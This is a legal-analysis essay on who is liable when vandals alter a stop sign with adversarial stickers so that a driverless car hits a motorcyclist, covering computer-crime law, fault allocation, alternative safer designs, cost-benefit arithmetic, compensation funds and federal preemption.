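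Calo and colleagues discuss a very similar case. An engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to deface stop signs so that cars speed up, the company's founder uses it on signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car, and could cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court applied the Act to a man who jammed a police and emergency dispatch system with a radio signal. The founder could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which the defendant won money from a poker machine by pressing its buttons in an order that exposed a software flaw. The court refused to call this hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure. Calo and colleagues think the two sides are about equally strong.

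Later work favours the founder. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that inputs designed to fool a model probably don't break the Act. The paper considers a customer of an online image-recognition service, but one of its reasons also applies to stickers. The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information, and a tricked model gives a wrong answer while its files and software stay intact. A prosecutor could reply that a car which can't detect a stop sign has briefly lost some of the integrity of its information. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read another part of the Act narrowly and remarked that the Act's definition of damage focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files.

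A narrow reading of the Act would do little harm here, because state laws already punish people who tamper with signs or injure others. A broad reading could go too far, and Calo and colleagues point out that it might cover a traveller who wears make-up to avoid face recognition at an airport. The Act punishes attempts too, so a vandal might face a charge for every car that passed the sign, including those with human drivers. It has no exception for research, so people who test stickers on real cars would have reason to worry. Calo and colleagues want Congress to clarify the Act and exempt such work.

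The motorcyclist could not use the Act to sue the car's designer in any case. It lets some victims sue a hacker, but it does not make anyone liable for designing a product with a vulnerability.

### The missing vandal's share of the damages

The motorcyclist can sue the vandal under ordinary state law and would probably win, but few vandals could pay $5 million. Household insurance usually excludes injuries that the policyholder intended. The motorcyclist has nobody to sue if the police never identify the vandal.

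The vandal's share of the blame can still determine how much the motorcyclist receives. Suppose a jury sets damages at $5 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the unknown vandal and 40% to the designer. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only their own share, the designer owes $2 million and the motorcyclist goes without the other $3 million. In a state that makes wrongdoers jointly liable, the designer owes the full $5 million and can try to recover $3 million from the vandal.

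States also disagree about whether a jury may assign a share of fault to someone who acted intentionally. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a suit over a shooting in a shopping-centre car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that it may not, because a business that should have guarded against a crime could otherwise use that crime to reduce what it owes. The Restatement reaches a similar result by requiring someone who fails to protect a person from a specific risk of attack to pay the attacker's share as well. The motorcyclist would say that sign tampering is such a risk. The designer would answer that a carmaker, unlike a landlord or a shop, never undertook to protect strangers from criminals.

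### Hijackers, bomb-makers and sticker vandals

The designer's most natural defence is that a criminal caused the crash, but American courts reject it when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* illustrates the rule with a landlord who must fit a secure lock on the front door. The lock is meant to keep burglars out, so a burglary doesn't excuse the landlord for failing to fit one.

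Judge Alvin Hellerstein applied this reasoning to Boeing in the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). He held that the company owed a duty to people killed and injured when hijackers crashed two planes it had made into the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania. The plaintiffs argued that Boeing should have designed stronger cockpit doors. FlightGlobal quoted the company's reply, "The issue at hand is terrorism not negligence". Hellerstein let the claims continue, but the suits over deaths and injuries ended before any jury decided whether the doors were defective.

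Fertiliser makers had more success with the same defence. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made ammonium nitrate. *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, by the law firm Riker Danzig, describes the owner's claim that a process patented in 1968 could have stopped the fertiliser from detonating, by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser at little extra cost. One stated purpose of the patent was to deter bombers, and protesters had already used ammonium nitrate to blow up a university building in Wisconsin. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the dismissal in 1999. It did not think the makers should have foreseen the bombing, and it stressed that the bombers had made a safe product dangerous by mixing it with other ingredients.

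The sticker case is closer to the cockpit door case, because the vandal changes nothing in the car. The car fails at a job its maker gave it, on public streets where anybody can reach a sign. But airlines had faced hijackers for decades before 2001, while sign attacks have no known victims. The designer could also argue that a camera is meant to read signs, not to keep criminals out as a lock is. That argument is fair for a computed pattern that only a specialist could produce, but weak for tape or graffiti, because a car has to read signs in whatever state it finds them. A judge would probably leave the question to a jury.

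### Whether published attacks give notice

In September 2022 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issued *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, which recommends that manufacturers consider the risk of people manipulating a vehicle's sensors. Its examples, quoted in Nelson Law's *NHTSA “Levels Up” its Cybersecurity Best Practices*, include "road sign modification," false GPS signals and blinded cameras. With this document and nearly a decade of published sticker experiments, the motorcyclist could easily show that the designer should have known of the danger.

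The designer could reply that the guidance is non-binding, as Hunton's *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices* explains, and that a recommendation to consider a risk doesn't specify how much to spend on it. The designer could also point out that most of the published attacks Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. A company that had read all the research could reasonably have concluded that attacks were possible but seldom worked. Its defense would be much weaker if its own tests, or a researcher's warning, had shown that this kind of sticker fooled its cars.

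To prove that the designer was careless, the motorcyclist doesn't have to show that it foresaw these particular stickers. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally careless, because carelessness depends on the risk a person creates, not on the outcome. Jurors should also judge the designer by what it knew or should have known at the time.

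Proximate cause is harder for the motorcyclist to prove, because a claim can fail if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events. The designer would describe the chain in detail, from the shape of the pattern to the angle of the sun, to make it seem unexpected, while the motorcyclist would describe it more generally as a car running a stop sign.

Abungu's proposal that courts accept broad categories of harm when they decide on duty would not change this dispute much. The proposed category would cover all personal injuries from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous AI agent. The proposal is aimed at states such as New York, where courts look closely at the facts before accepting that a defendant owed any duty of care, and a judge can dismiss the case at that stage. But carmakers can seldom win on duty anyway. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court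 held that a carmaker's duty of care extends beyond the dealer who bought the car, and courts have since extended it to bystanders.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected to dropping foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that developers could at least choose more transparent models. That answer is weak for road signs, because the simple models Abungu has in mind, such as decision trees, are poor at interpreting photographs. The motorcyclist doesn't need Abungu's answer, though, because the objection concerns only unforeseeable harm and sign tampering was on a federal list of risks.

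### Three candidates for a safer design

In a state that uses the risk-utility test, the motorcyclist must usually name a reasonable alternative design.

A map check is the most promising safeguard. The car would store the locations of known stop signs and stop there even if the camera detected nothing. This works better for a hidden stop sign than for an altered speed limit, because the car doesn't have to choose between the limit on the map and the one on the sign. If the map is out of date, the usual result is one unnecessary stop. Waymo's cars already use detailed maps, so the motorcyclist could point to a working example, as the plaintiffs in the Miami trial pointed to General Motors. The designer's best reply is that a map can't include a sign that went up yesterday, but that reply would fail if this sign had stood there for years.

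A second sensor could help in two ways. Stickers don't change the sign's eight-sided outline, and Calo and colleagues suggest that lidar might still detect the sign. Lidar or radar might also detect the motorcycle. A car that brakes for crossing traffic is safer whatever made it miss the sign, although it may brake too late at a junction with a blocked view. These sensors cost far more than a map check, and the designer would say that nobody buys them to protect against stickers.

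Robust training is the weakest of the three, because it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images and the standard methods don't prepare it for stickers. The motorcyclist would need an expert to train a version of the designer's model that recognised this sign and did no worse on others. That would require a lot of money and access to the model through the court's disclosure process.

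Under the consumer-expectations test, the motorcyclist would not need to make this search. The test also looks favourable because an ordinary person expects a driverless car to stop at a sign that people can read.

### Working out the cost of care

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

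B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. The risk-utility test makes a similar comparison, though courts may add other factors.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 per car and prevents every crash caused by an altered sign. Each car stays on the road for ten years, and a crash causes $5 million of harm. If the yearly chance of such a crash is 1 in 10 million per car, the expected loss is

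0.0000001 × 10 × $5,000,000 = $5

In this example, which uses invented figures, the safeguard costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of $5, so the formula doesn't require the designer to fit it. If a crash were ten times as likely, the expected loss would be $50, and the designer should have fitted the safeguard.

| Yearly chance per car | Crashes among a million cars over ten years | Expected loss per car | $20 safeguard |
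|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $5 | Not required |
| 1 in 2.5 million | 4 | $20 | Break-even |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | $50 | Required |

Experts could estimate the cost of the safeguard fairly precisely, but nobody knows the probability of such a crash, which could change quickly. One widely shared video of a car running a stop sign altered with stickers could move a designer from the first row of the table to the last. The designer would then have to repeat the calculation for cars already on the road, because a software update can often add the safeguard.

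The motorcyclist can partly avoid this problem by also counting crashes that happen when a sign is hidden or missing by accident. Branches cover stop signs and storms knock them down, and a map check helps in those cases too. If such crashes have a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million per car, they add $25 to the $5 expected loss from attacks, for a total of $30. A map check that prevented 80% of these crashes would save $24 per car, which would justify its $20 price, even though preventing attacks alone would not. The designer could answer that needless stops cause rear-end collisions. If those cost $10 per car, the net saving would fall to $14 and the safeguard would again fail the test.

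An expensive sensor is much harder to justify this way. At $500 per car, it would be worth its price only if the yearly chance of such a crash were at least 1 in 100,000, so the motorcyclist would have to justify it almost entirely by the other accidents it prevents.

Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues against letting the formula decide such cases, because people have a duty to prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even where a strict comparison of costs and benefits would let them stop sooner. On that view, a $20 safeguard seems a small expense on a car that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, even if the expected loss is only $5. The designer's best answer is that engineers could probably think of a thousand such safeguards, which together would add $20,000 to the price.

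### Poor security as a comparison

Calo and colleagues are toughest on designers when they compare systems that are easily tricked to poor computer security. They worry that if tricking a machine isn't hacking, a company may think its duty to protect customers from hackers does not cover tricks, and so have less incentive to prevent them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, already acts against companies whose security is so weak that it is unfair to customers. Calo and colleagues suggest that it could treat poor resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfairness. This would put pressure on companies without widening the criminal law, though it would not pay the motorcyclist's hospital bills.

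The comparison with security is weak in one respect, because a company that stores passwords unprotected has ignored a cheap fix that everyone in the industry knows, whereas researchers have broken most of the proposed defences against adversarial examples. Standards bodies and NHTSA have published much guidance in recent years, but none of it sets a minimum level of performance on altered signs. Calo and colleagues can fairly answer that they ask only for protection against known techniques. A designer who can't make the camera reliable can still check its readings against a map, much as a bank limits withdrawals because it knows that some customers will lose their cards.

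### A tax on safety features

Strict liability may also punish designers who did everything right, an objection known as the "perfection tax". Under the Third Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. An airbag's design specifies the physical conditions that should trigger it, so an airbag that follows its specification has not malfunctioned even if somebody gets hurt. AI developers tend to state safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the intended design and counts as a malfunction, even if no one could have prevented it. A company that programs its car to avoid more kinds of harm therefore takes on strict liability for more of them.

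The proposed remedy returns to an older idea of strict liability, from the Second Restatement of 1965, in which the test is whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a safety feature to work every time, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction.

A court could avoid the tax more simply by separating the car's design from its maker's hopes for it, and treating the missed stop sign as a possible design defect, like other flaws in learned perception. The motorcyclist would still have to show that the design was unreasonable. The remedy also overlooks bystanders. A warning may lower what the car's buyer or passenger expects, but the motorcyclist never saw it and had no chance to refuse the risk. If the test is to protect people outside the car, courts must also consider what those people are entitled to expect.

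### Paying the victim from a fund

If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million, the designer may have acted reasonably, and the motorcyclist could lose a negligence claim. American states compensate victims of crime, but they usually cap payments far below $5 million.

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) propose filling this kind of gap with guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by the AI industry and modelled on those that protect customers of failed banks. A scheme would pay quickly when a lawsuit had little chance because the harm was unforeseeable, or when the case was too complex or expensive to bring. Ordinary liability would still cover everything else. They oppose stretching strict liability to cover these cases because they think it would discourage innovation and hide the problem of foreseeability without solving it.

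In the invented example, a levy of $5 per car would cover the expected losses, before administrative costs. That is a quarter of the price of the safeguard, so a fund suits cases in which the formula does not require the safeguard. The main danger is that makers who all pay the same levy have no reason to improve. A scheme could charge more for cars that do badly in tests with altered signs, or pay the victim first and then sue any designer who had been careless. Either approach would bring back some of the expert disputes that the fund was meant to avoid, but the motorcyclist would be paid without waiting for the outcome.

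### What Congress could change

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so Congress could change the result by overriding it. Under the existing vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a maker from liability under state common law. Still, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

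That decision could matter soon. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If the final rules deliberately leave makers free to choose how their cars detect signs, the designer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for omitting a map check. The suit should be able to proceed if the rules simply don't mention the subject.

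Bills about AI in general could have a similar effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Whether such a law would block the motorcyclist's claim depends on its wording. If it overrode only state statutes about AI, it would not affect ordinary negligence and product liability claims. But if it barred any state "requirement", it might block them too, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court read that word, in a law on medical devices, to include duties that courts enforce through damages.

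*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits, and those records could become evidence in later lawsuits. By early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals on the most advanced models, and none of the proposals would override stronger state laws. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It targets the largest general-purpose models, so it probably would not cover a specialised model that reads road signs.

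Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse them. The senators are mainly concerned with cyberattacks. But a vandal could ask an AI agent to compute a sticker pattern, and such a law might then let the motorcyclist also sue the company that made the agent.
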